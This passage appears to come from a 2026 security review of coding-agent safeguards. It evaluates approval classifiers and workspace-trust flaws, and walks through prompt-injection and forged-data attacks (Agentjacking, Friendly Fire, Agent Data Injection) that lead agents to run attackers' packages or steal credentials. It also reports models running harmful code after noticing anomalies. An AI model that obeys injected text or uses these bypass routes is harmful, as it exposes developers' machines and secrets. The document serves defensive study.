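| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, requiring approval from both a human reviewer and the classifier would have stopped an action 943 times, only six more than the classifier alone.

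However, the testers had less to lose than most developers, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy their own code or expose their own passwords. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The 13.6% catch rate is probably too low for developers working on their own projects, but even five times that rate would be only 68%. The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't easily explain that decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

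The design favours the classifier in two other ways. A clearly dangerous command that has nothing to do with the task is easier to catch than an overeager action, which usually has some connection to what the user wanted. The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands the classifier caught. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate from the same experiment. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is not a substitute, because it comes from different traffic and an earlier version.

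Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for severity of harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

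These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less risky work. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment but can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

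Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results. It reports that users at its business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That interest is a reason to replicate the results, though it hardly explains a gap as wide as 13.6% versus 89%.

### Attacks on the classifier

Anthropic also had two outside organisations attack auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models and sells a monitoring product for agents, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks and failures into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work, and Apollo tested again.

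Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines the attacks Anthropic had studied with a second set it never received. On the second set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Applied to a starting rate of 12%, those changes would leave a miss rate of about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that the exercise took place but gives no error rates. It lists open questions for anyone who builds such a monitor, including what counts as a user's authorisation and how much the monitor should be allowed to read.

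In Trajectory Labs' prompt injection tests, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% of attempts against Codex in Auto-review mode did.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4%. This limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of independent attempts. But a trick that fails against a model once will often fail again, so ten repeats of one trick provide less information than ten different tricks. If the repeats added no information, n would be 72 and the limit about 4%. The proper limit lies between 0.4% and 4%, and applies only to attacks similar to those in the set.

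The test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks without it. With no safeguards on top, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Auto-review made a larger measurable difference in Codex, where it cut the success rate by more than two thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

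The comparison has limits as a ranking of products. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension, and the OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. But Trajectory had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, which gave Claude no obvious advantage.

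### Limits that nobody wrote down

The classifiers did much worse when independent researchers tested them on ordinary requests with no attacker involved. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The benchmark deliberately leaves the limits of each request vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only that user's own files, but the request doesn't include this limit.

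Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), the Codex reviewer approved 78 of 84 (93%), and Qwen Code's classifier approved 28 of 35 (80%). The three blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of them distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones. These percentages can't be used to rank the products, because each classifier judged its own agent's proposals, and Claude Code's agent proposed far fewer forbidden actions than Codex's.

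The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so no reviewer could have applied it from the text alone. A developer may know, for example, that the other files belong to a colleague. This is an advantage of human approval, provided the developer reads the approval prompt.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated its limits, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

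| | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat of the first test, and the classifiers' decisions varied between runs. Claude Code's classifier approved 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 forbidden actions in three runs.

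Stating the limits helped the agents even more. All three ran the full tasks again with the extra sentence, and none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and what a busy developer writes would be less reliable. But writing one clear sentence about whose files to delete takes far less effort than reading dozens of prompts.

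A stronger classifier model did not solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues had reported that more powerful models judged both risk and intent better in OpenAI's tests, but here a stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of the 84 forbidden Codex actions, while the usual model approved 77. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of 24 forbidden actions, but it refused to answer every request that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so wrongful blocks also rose, from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

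Codex's reviewer also had a problem weighing its findings. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk. In nearly all these cases, it mentioned that the effects would be small or reversible. A user who has set a limit may not accept that reasoning.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

Even with perfect instructions, Anthropic's classifier would miss some harm, because the effects of a command such as `make clean` depend on the project's own scripts. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect, and it can do so when the agent wrote the script earlier in the session. If the script came with the project, the classifier never receives its contents, because the agent read them through a tool call and tool results are not passed to the classifier.

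In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool damages the project, each paired with a safe version that has the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval step. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Code's own software, but with a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. The figures are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic's customers use.

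Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gives a model a short report of what happened. The model then accepts the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's classifier, with the same agent and reviewer models, the harm rates fell to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks and 10.0% on the broader set. The report also reduced the share of safe twins that Caper's reviewer wrongly blocked, from 61.8% to 1.0%.

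The same researchers designed Caper and the hidden-damage tasks, so others should test it before relying on these numbers. The method also depends on isolation. Caper runs commands with the network switched off because a password sent out during a trial run can't be taken back. A malicious program could also behave well during the trial.

### Is a classifier a security boundary?

A security boundary holds no matter what the agent attempts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say their classifiers are not security boundaries. OpenAI states that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) states that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective" and can't stand alone. Anthropic relies on sandboxes and egress control for hard limits, and on auto mode to "pick up the slack" where those are absent.

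Anthropic has at times sounded more confident in public. Shortly before the default changed, Willison quoted Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that ran an outsider's code on the machine. Rehberger says Anthropic declined to treat the report as a vulnerability and replied that auto mode is a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary has to be isolation by the operating system and control over outgoing connections. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which is much the same technical view as Anthropic's.

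An exercise inside Anthropic in February, before auto mode existed, supports that view. A researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt that included instructions to steal cloud credentials, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 trials. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for blocking an action when the request itself comes from an attacker. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should block even when the user requests them, including sending secrets to outsiders. The classifier would then block the February theft if it recognised it, but egress control would stop the transfer even if it didn't.

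The remaining disagreement is about the default. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code have started in auto mode on every plan, with few exceptions. One exception is for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, where sessions start in manual mode. Auto mode works independently of Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer who accepts the default gets the classifier whether or not the boundary that Anthropic recommends is in place. In Codex, by contrast, the reviewer handles only requests to leave a sandbox that already exists.

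The effect of the new default depends on what a developer did before. Developers who used to bypass all checks gain a safeguard. Judging by the August evidence, those who approved prompts without reading them gain one too. Anthropic itself called the switch "arguably a regression" for developers who review every action carefully. Such developers seem to be rare, but they may be the ones in charge of the most sensitive systems.

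A default classifier also gives many machines the same weakness. An attack that gets past it may work against every user, whereas developers who review actions themselves make different mistakes. However, Anthropic can correct a central classifier for all users at once, which it can't do for inattentive people.

For changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review each action. An ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode, so developers can require human approval for a few commands without bringing back the dozens of prompts that led them to stop reading. But ask rules match the text of a command, so they have the same gaps as deny rules.

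## How can opening a project run an attacker's code?

A repository can contain instructions for the harness as well as code. When a developer opens a project in a coding agent, the harness may load the project's settings, start programs named in those settings and call Git, all before the model reads anything. An attacker who gets a developer to open a malicious project can use these steps to run code without manipulating the model. Approval classifiers don't check these start-up commands because they only check actions that the model proposes.

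### What a repository can carry

Teams keep agent settings files in the repository so that everyone who clones (copies) the project gets the same configuration. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change these files. *Caught in the Hook*, a study by the security company Check Point (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), points out that developers think of them as metadata and rarely review them as carefully as code.

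| What the project supplies | Ordinary use | How it can run or redirect something |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Formatting a file after each edit | The harness runs the hook's command at a set moment, such as the start of a session |
| Local MCP server | Giving the agent access to a database | The harness starts the server as a program on the developer's machine |
| Environment values | Setting options for the session | They can change which program a familiar command name leads to, or which server the harness contacts |
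| Git's own settings | Speeding up the search for changed files | Git runs a command named in the settings |

Instructions in the project's text can also mislead the model later, but nothing in the table depends on that.

### Workspace trust, step by step

The main protection is workspace trust, the user's one-time decision that a project folder may load its own settings and run its own code. A typical start has four steps:

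1. Open: the developer starts the harness in the project folder.
2. Load settings: the harness reads the project's configuration.
3. Ask for trust: the harness shows a dialog and waits for an answer.
4. Run: if the user accepts, the harness applies the settings and starts the project's hooks and servers.

Reading a settings file in step 2 is harmless as long as nothing in it takes effect yet. If the harness applies a setting immediately, the project's code can run before the user has answered the question. Rashidi describes this as a flaw in which an action meant to follow a check can happen before the check is complete. Even when the steps are in the right order, the protection can fail if the dialog misleads the user about what a "yes" permits.

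### Three flaws in Claude Code

Donenfeld and Vanunu found both kinds of failure in Claude Code. They reported three flaws to Anthropic over about three months and published all three on 25 February 2026, after Anthropic had fixed them.

| Flaw | When it took effect | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks ran without a further prompt | After the user accepted the folder | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
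| A project could approve its own MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | Before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
| A project could redirect the user's API key (CVE-2026-21852) | Before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

Claude Code's trust dialog didn't make clear that hooks could run without further approval. In the dialog, Anthropic warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and in a normal session the agent did ask before running shell commands, so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected it to ask before running hooks too. They added a hook to a test project to open the calculator, and when they accepted the dialog, the calculator opened without another prompt. Anthropic fixed this by making the warning more explicit.

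The new dialog included a notice that commands from the project's MCP file might run, which made it harder to trick a user into accepting. But Claude Code also had settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, and the repository could contain those settings. With them in place, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog, before the user had answered it. Anthropic fixed this so that no MCP server starts before the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain. Rashidi lists version 1.0.111 as the first without CVE-2025-59536.

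CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, without running a command. Claude Code sent requests containing the key to Anthropic's servers before the user had answered the trust question, and a project could redirect those requests to an attacker's server. Anthropic now holds back all API requests until the user has confirmed trust. The flaw is rated 7.5 for severity, lower than the 8.8 for CVE-2025-59536, but it could affect more people than the one who opened the project. An API key can belong to a workspace shared by a whole team, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key gave them access to files that other members had uploaded. An attacker could also delete those files or run up charges.

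### Git commands before the question

Claude Code had another problem at start-up because it ran Git to get information about the project. Some Git settings specify a program for Git to run, and Git reads them from a hidden folder inside the project. Whoever prepared that folder could therefore choose a program that ran as soon as Claude Code used Git to check the project's status.

Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, describes how Anthropic's first fix fell short. Nizry works for Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools. Version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped making the status call before the trust question, but version 2.0.50 still made five other Git calls at that point, and at least one of them could also start a program of the attacker's choosing. Nizry found two more routes through Claude Code's own project settings. Anthropic had closed all of these by 16 December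 2025, in version 2.0.71. (Rashidi places the fix for the API-key flaw in version 2.0.65, so it probably reached users at least 12 days before the date in Check Point's timeline.)

According to Manifold Security in The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), version 2.1.193, from June 2026, made the status call at start-up again, nearly eight months after the first fix. Anthropic had removed the call again by version 2.1.196.

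Manifold disclosed eight such flaws across seven agents on 2 September. Goose, Cursor and Claude Code had shipped fixes, but when Manifold retested on 1 September, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build still ran commands that a repository supplied, as did Claude Code through a second route. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same problem in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups, so attackers could probably find it too.

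Nizry writes that cloning a malicious repository and starting Claude Code in it would have been enough, which is true for the agent's settings file because Git copies it like any other file. It is not true for Manifold's attack, which relies on the sender's private Git settings. An ordinary clone leaves those out, so the attack works only if the project arrives with its hidden Git folder intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. Developers do receive projects that way, but less often than they clone them.

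This class of flaw is older than coding agents, and editor makers had documented it before new harnesses repeated it. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors both had to fix a similar trust bypass through Git, with CVEs dated 2021 and 2022.

### What starts after the user says yes

Once the user trusts a project, its code can run even if the agent performs every step in the correct order. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) compares what Codex and Claude Code allow after the user grants that trust.

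| After the user trusts the project | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Codex skips each hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition | No equivalent review |
| Environment values | A project can set them for its MCP servers | A project can set them for the session and the programs it starts |
| Route that Datadog demonstrated | A local MCP server that starts when the project opens | A substitute for Git that Claude Code calls at start-up |

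OpenAI added the hook review in stages. Since version 0.129.0, Codex has stored a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's definition, and it asks for another review if the definition changes. Datadog's researchers then got the same result without a hook by putting a local MCP server in the project's Codex configuration. Codex started the server as soon as they opened the trusted project. The server's code ran at startup, so the model didn't have to use the server.

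In Claude Code, they used the project's environment settings to change where the machine looks for programs. When Claude Code called Git to gather context, it ran a program from the repository instead. That program could pass the request on to the real Git, so the session carried on normally. Neither route needed a reply from the model or approval for a shell command.

Datadog, which sells a product that monitors coding agents, demonstrated that these routes exist and that guarding one kind of file has limits. Its demonstrations don't show how often attackers use either route, or that Codex is safer overall because it reviews hooks. The Codex review also covers only the hook's definition, so if the definition names a script, someone can change the script without changing the hash. Exact allow rules have the same weakness.

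Datadog doubts that blocking risky environment values one by one could work, because any program can give its own meaning to such a value.

### When the agent runs Git by itself

In Cursor versions before 2.5, CVE-2026-26268 allowed an attacker's code to run outside the sandbox after the project was opened, while the agent was working.

Researchers at the security company Novee, who found the flaw in Cursor, combined two ordinary features of Git. One is the hook, a script that can run when someone switches to another version of the code. The other is that a project can contain a second repository stored as ordinary files. Git doesn't normally copy hooks when a developer clones a repository, but it does copy those files, including any hook among them. According to VPNCentral's *Cursor AI coding agent flaw lets malicious repositories run code*, a developer might only ask for an explanation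 of the codebase. The agent could then follow instructions in the project, run a Git operation in the nested repository and set off the hook.

A person who ran the same Git command there would also trigger the hook. The difference, Novee's Levkovich argues in a CSO Online article copied on longform.social, is that Cursor runs Git without being told to. The developer asked for an explanation and had no reason to think about hooks.

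The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), describes a different route, in which a hijacked agent writes the hook into poorly protected Git settings and Git runs it later. Write protection for those settings would stop a hijacked agent from planting a hook, but it wouldn't remove one that arrived with the project. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* gives the vulnerability a severity score of 8.1, while the CSO Online article cites 9.9 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

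GitHub's Copilot CLI had a problem with nested repositories similar to Cursor's before version 1.0.43. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45033* counts more than 15 Git settings that can specify a command to run. A fix that blocks only the setting used in a researcher's demonstration would leave the others open.

A separate Cursor flaw on Windows required no action by the agent. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* explains that the editor looked for Git in several places, including the project folder, and could run a fake Git program it found there. This happened when the project opened and again at intervals, with no prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and lists version 3.2.16 as affected. Mindgard published the details because it believed nobody was interested in fixing the flaw.

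### Plugin4Shell: a reviewed version that wasn't the one installed

Developers also add code to an agent through plugins, which can bundle MCP servers with written instructions for the model. Many plugins come from marketplaces, which are catalogues that list where to download each one. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, identified by a 40-character hash, to prevent the plugin from changing after a review. The agent should then install exactly that version.

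AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned version from Git without checking that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make that request return different code, which would run with the developer's permissions. The agent would still record the pinned version as installed.

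*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line repair in which the agent, after downloading the plugin, compares what is on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ. Each agent needs its own repair because the marketplace has no view of what the agent installs. AIR told the four vendors in June, and their responses varied widely.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
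| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by 21 September |
| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it, because it is retiring the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared these responses with the vendors' pages in late September. OpenAI lists the change in its public changelog, but none of the nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentions it. A company that uses release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install this one quickly. There was no CVE either, so the usual tools for tracking known flaws had no identifier to match. GitHub's documentation still described a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository.

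AIR sells a plugin marketplace and states that its customers were unaffected, so it benefits from alarm about the alternatives. Its phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to the reach of the four products. An attacker must control the repository behind a plugin that the victim has installed, through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a repository that has changed hands. Gaining that control is a real obstacle, but pinning is meant to protect users when an attacker already has it. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent can install the altered plugin automatically.

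Even a correct pin covers only the plugin's own files. Red Hat (2026) notes that a plugin may connect to an MCP server on someone else's machine, and the owner of that server can change what it returns without a new commit or any review.

### Does trusting a folder mean accepting its code?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to use Codex and Claude Code only in repositories they trust. On this view, a user who accepts a folder has accepted the code in it, so a hook that runs afterwards is working as intended. This view has considerable merit because a developer who asks an agent to fix a failing test will soon run the project's code anyway, and a malicious test can do as much damage as a malicious hook. Datadog's point about environment values also supports it, because if nobody can list every setting that might run something, no dialog can list them all.

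But the argument covers only what happens after the user has said yes. It doesn't apply to CVE-2025-59536 or CVE-2026-21852, where the project's contents took effect before the user had answered, and Anthropic treated both as vulnerabilities. It also doesn't cover Plugin4Shell, because the agent installed a different version from the one a marketplace had reviewed.

Vendors can also misjudge which code a user has decided to trust. Lumia Security reported that Cursor's tool for reviewing pull requests could run hooks from the proposed change. Cursor closed the report as "informational" and "out-of-scope", apparently assuming that the victim had to clone the repository by hand. But someone who asks for a review of a stranger's change hasn't yet decided to trust it. Lumia Security proposed comparing the changed text without switching to the stranger's branch, as Claude Code did in Lumia's test.

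The main objection to running code once the user trusts a project is that the user can't know what they are agreeing to. Datadog calls deciding whether a repository is trustworthy a "hard (impossible) call", and many people open an unfamiliar project in an agent to find out what it contains. Microsoft described a campaign in which fake recruiters exploited this by asking developers to clone and trust a malicious project. A one-time approval also covers later changes. If an attacker uses a colleague's stolen account to add a hook to a project that the team trusted months ago, Codex prompts the user to review the new hook, but Claude Code has no equivalent review.

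More specific questions would therefore help, and the Codex hook review shows that they are practical. They would also appear far less often than command prompts, because a project's hooks rarely change. That should reduce approval fatigue, though nobody has measured whether people read these reviews more carefully. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and even a careful reader can learn little from a hook that only names a script. The trust question is also useful only if someone is there to answer it, and there rarely is in an automated build system.

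Datadog advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive credentials. The company has a product to sell, but this precaution doesn't require it. Malicious code could still run in that environment, but there would be no SSH keys or cloud tokens for it to steal.

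## How does text that an agent reads become a command that it runs?

To attack through the model, an attacker only needs to put text where an agent will read it. The agent fetches the text during a legitimate task, and the model treats some of it as guidance. The model then proposes a command that looks like a sensible next step, and the harness runs that command with the permissions inherited from the developer. A malicious project can also run code at start-up, before the model has read anything.

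The first two stages, reading strangers' text and following guidance in it, are normal behaviour for a coding agent. NVIDIA found that Cursor's standing instructions to the model included consulting a project's pull requests and issues, which anyone can write on a public project. A developer who asks an agent to get a project running also expects it to follow the installation notes, so an attacker's text only has to resemble such notes.

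### Four demonstrations

Four groups demonstrated in 2026 that text an agent reads can become a command it runs, each using a different entry point. Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection for AI agents, describes "agentjacking" in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). The attack starts with a false error report. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) used a repository in which every file looks harmless. They wrote for 0DIN, a Mozilla business that pays researchers for reports of AI flaws and sells security scanning.

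The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that opposes rushing AI agents into critical infrastructure, published Friendly Fire, an attack on agents that check other people's code for security problems. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can falsify information about where text came from.

| Demonstration | Where the text enters | What the user asks for | Coding agents tested | Result |
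|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentjacking | An error report in a monitoring service | Fix the open errors | Claude Code, Cursor, Codex | 85% success across the agents, according to Tenet |
| 0DIN's repository | Setup notes and an error message | Get the project running | Claude Code | Attacker gained control of the machine; no success rate |
| Friendly Fire | A library's documentation | Test the library's security | Claude Code, Codex | Repeated success; no rate |
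| Agent Data Injection | A GitHub comment or pull request | Apply the maintainer's fix, or review and merge a change | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | All three vulnerable; no rate for each agent |

### False reports inside trusted tools

The Agentjacking attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website submits its reports with a key that only permits sending them, and Sentry tells customers they can safely publish this key in the site's code. Anyone who copies the key can send a false report. When a developer asks an agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server. The attacker's text looks just like Sentry's own advice and recommends a software package, which the agent downloads and runs. According to Tenet Security, the attacker can then obtain cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private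 repositories.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agents ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. Such instructions help only if the model can identify untrusted data, and here the false report arrived through a tool the developer had chosen to connect.

The 85% success rate covers several products together, so it can't be used to rank them. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with public keys that would accept false reports, but an organisation is at risk only if it also connects a coding agent to Sentry and lets the agent run commands. Tenet has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the attack can now be stopped only at the agent's runtime. But Sentry acknowledged the problem, so Tenet isn't the only source for the mechanism.

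In August, Tenet showed that other monitoring tools have the same weakness. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack through Cloudflare, a company that routes and filters web traffic. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request and copies it word for word into a log. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent follows the instructions in the log and points the organisation's web domain at the attacker's. Tenet reports that this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If that means nine of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 60% to 98%.

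False text can also gain credibility as it passes between agents. SC Media reports that Seer, Sentry's error-analysis agent, can present the attacker's "resolution" as its own finding. Cursor then treats the finding as reliable and runs the package.

### Setup steps and security checks

In 0DIN's demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The project won't start until a setup step has been run, and its error message names that step. Claude Code runs it, as a developer probably would. The setup script then fetches a command from a source the attacker controls and executes it, which gives the attacker an interactive session under the developer's account. The attack needs no outside service that the developer already trusts, and the attacker can replace the command at any time without changing the repository.

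Hall and Engelbrecht argue that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack because the repository contains no malicious code. The final command is indeed absent from the repository, but a script that executes whatever an outsider sends back is a warning sign, and a careful reviewer could reject it for that reason. They also suggest that an agent should display everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts download, a defence that depends on someone noticing such warning signs.

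A vendor could reply that this user had already chosen to run the project. Friendly Fire is harder to dismiss this way, because someone who asks for a security check hasn't yet decided whether the code is safe.

The AI Now Institute asked Claude Code (in auto mode) and Codex (using Auto-review) to perform security testing on a modified copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up places on a map. The copy's documentation recommended a security check that secretly launched a harmful program, and both agents ran the check without asking the user. The attack used none of the project configuration files that require workspace trust.

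The AI Now Institute designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified files that didn't belong to the original library. In others, Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. Being better at spotting oddities wouldn't have prevented these failures, because the models had already found the evidence.

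The AI Now Institute reports that its demonstration succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since. The request was also ambiguous, since security testing can reasonably include running a project's own checks. A developer who only wants the code read could ask the agent not to execute anything from the project. Yang and colleagues found that agents stayed within such limits when the request stated them, but the study didn't test this with an attacker. The AI Now Institute also didn't try to escape a sandbox, so its result with Codex doesn't establish how much of the machine the program could have reached.

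### Forging the source

Agent Data Injection works even if a developer tells the agent to follow advice only from a project's maintainers, the people responsible for it.

When an agent reads the comments on a GitHub issue, it receives a series of records. GitHub fills in the author's name and role in each record, and the commenter writes the body. An attacker can write a body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a maintainer named as the author of the second. GitHub still stores this as one comment and ordinary software would read it that way, but the model may treat it as two and attribute the attacker's advice to the maintainer.

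Choi and colleagues use symbols to show the difference from ordinary prompt injection. Let I be the user's and developer's instructions, T the trusted data that a tool generates, such as an author's name, and U the untrusted data that anyone can write. The attacker adds text A to U. The symbol ≈ means that the model produces almost the same output in both cases.

- In ordinary prompt injection, model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U). The attacker's text works as an instruction.
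- In Agent Data Injection, model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U). The attacker's text works as a trusted fact.

In the second case, the agent is still doing what the user asked but relies on false information, so a check for departures from the user's task will find nothing wrong.

The forgery doesn't have to be exact. SQL injection requires the exact characters that a database treats as punctuation, but a language model has no such strict grammar. Choi and colleagues found that several incorrect kinds of punctuation misled GPT-5.2 about as often as the closest imitation did.

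They showed two ways to use this against coding agents. In the first, a user asked the agent to apply the maintainer's suggested fix for an error. The agent attributed a stranger's comment to a maintainer and installed the malicious package that the comment recommended. In the second, a user asked the agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. The attacker's description of the pull request contained a forged record of the agent fetching the code and finding a harmless change. The agent approved the pull request based on that record and merged the actual code, which was malicious.

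All three coding agents asked for approval before running these commands, but the approval prompt could repeat the forged claim. Claude Code described the package as one that the maintainer had suggested. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether people would approve a command after reading such a prompt. Anthropic's paid testers usually approved plainly dangerous commands, so a plausible explanation from the agent is unlikely to make people more careful.

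An approval classifier might do no better. The one in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive tool results, so it would have the user's request for the maintainer's fix and a matching command to install a package, but it couldn't check who wrote the advice. The Codex reviewer does receive tool results, so it could check, but the same forged record could mislead it.

### How often models accept the forgery

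Choi and colleagues confirmed that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are vulnerable, but measured success rates only for models and defences. They compared models by asking them questions about a tool's output, such as who wrote the first comment, and counting how often the answer contained the attacker's data. The structured records in these tests used JSON, a common format that labels each piece of data. In the web page tests, a fake button shared its identifier with a real one, which could make an agent with a browser click something the user never chose.

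| Model | Structured records | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

These are rates of wrong answers, and an agent that misidentifies an author won't always run a harmful command. All six models date from 2025, so the table doesn't describe the models developers use now. The larger models generally did better on web pages, but on structured records even the best model accepted nearly a third of the forgeries.

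A second experiment tested complete agents running GPT-5.2 on simulated office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Without added defences, 0.2% of 935 ordinary prompt injection attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 attacks that used forged data. Training against planted instructions had protected the model almost completely from them but had done little to protect it from forged data. A low success rate in a prompt injection test, like the one Trajectory Labs found for Claude models, therefore doesn't show that a model resists forged data unless the test included it.

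### Why filters miss ordinary-looking text

A filter for prompt injection searches incoming text for signs of an attack, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. Choi and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which detected 326 of the 935 ordinary injections (35%) and none of the 108 forged-data attacks. The forged data contained no suspicious demands, only the kinds of details that real records contain, such as names and dates.

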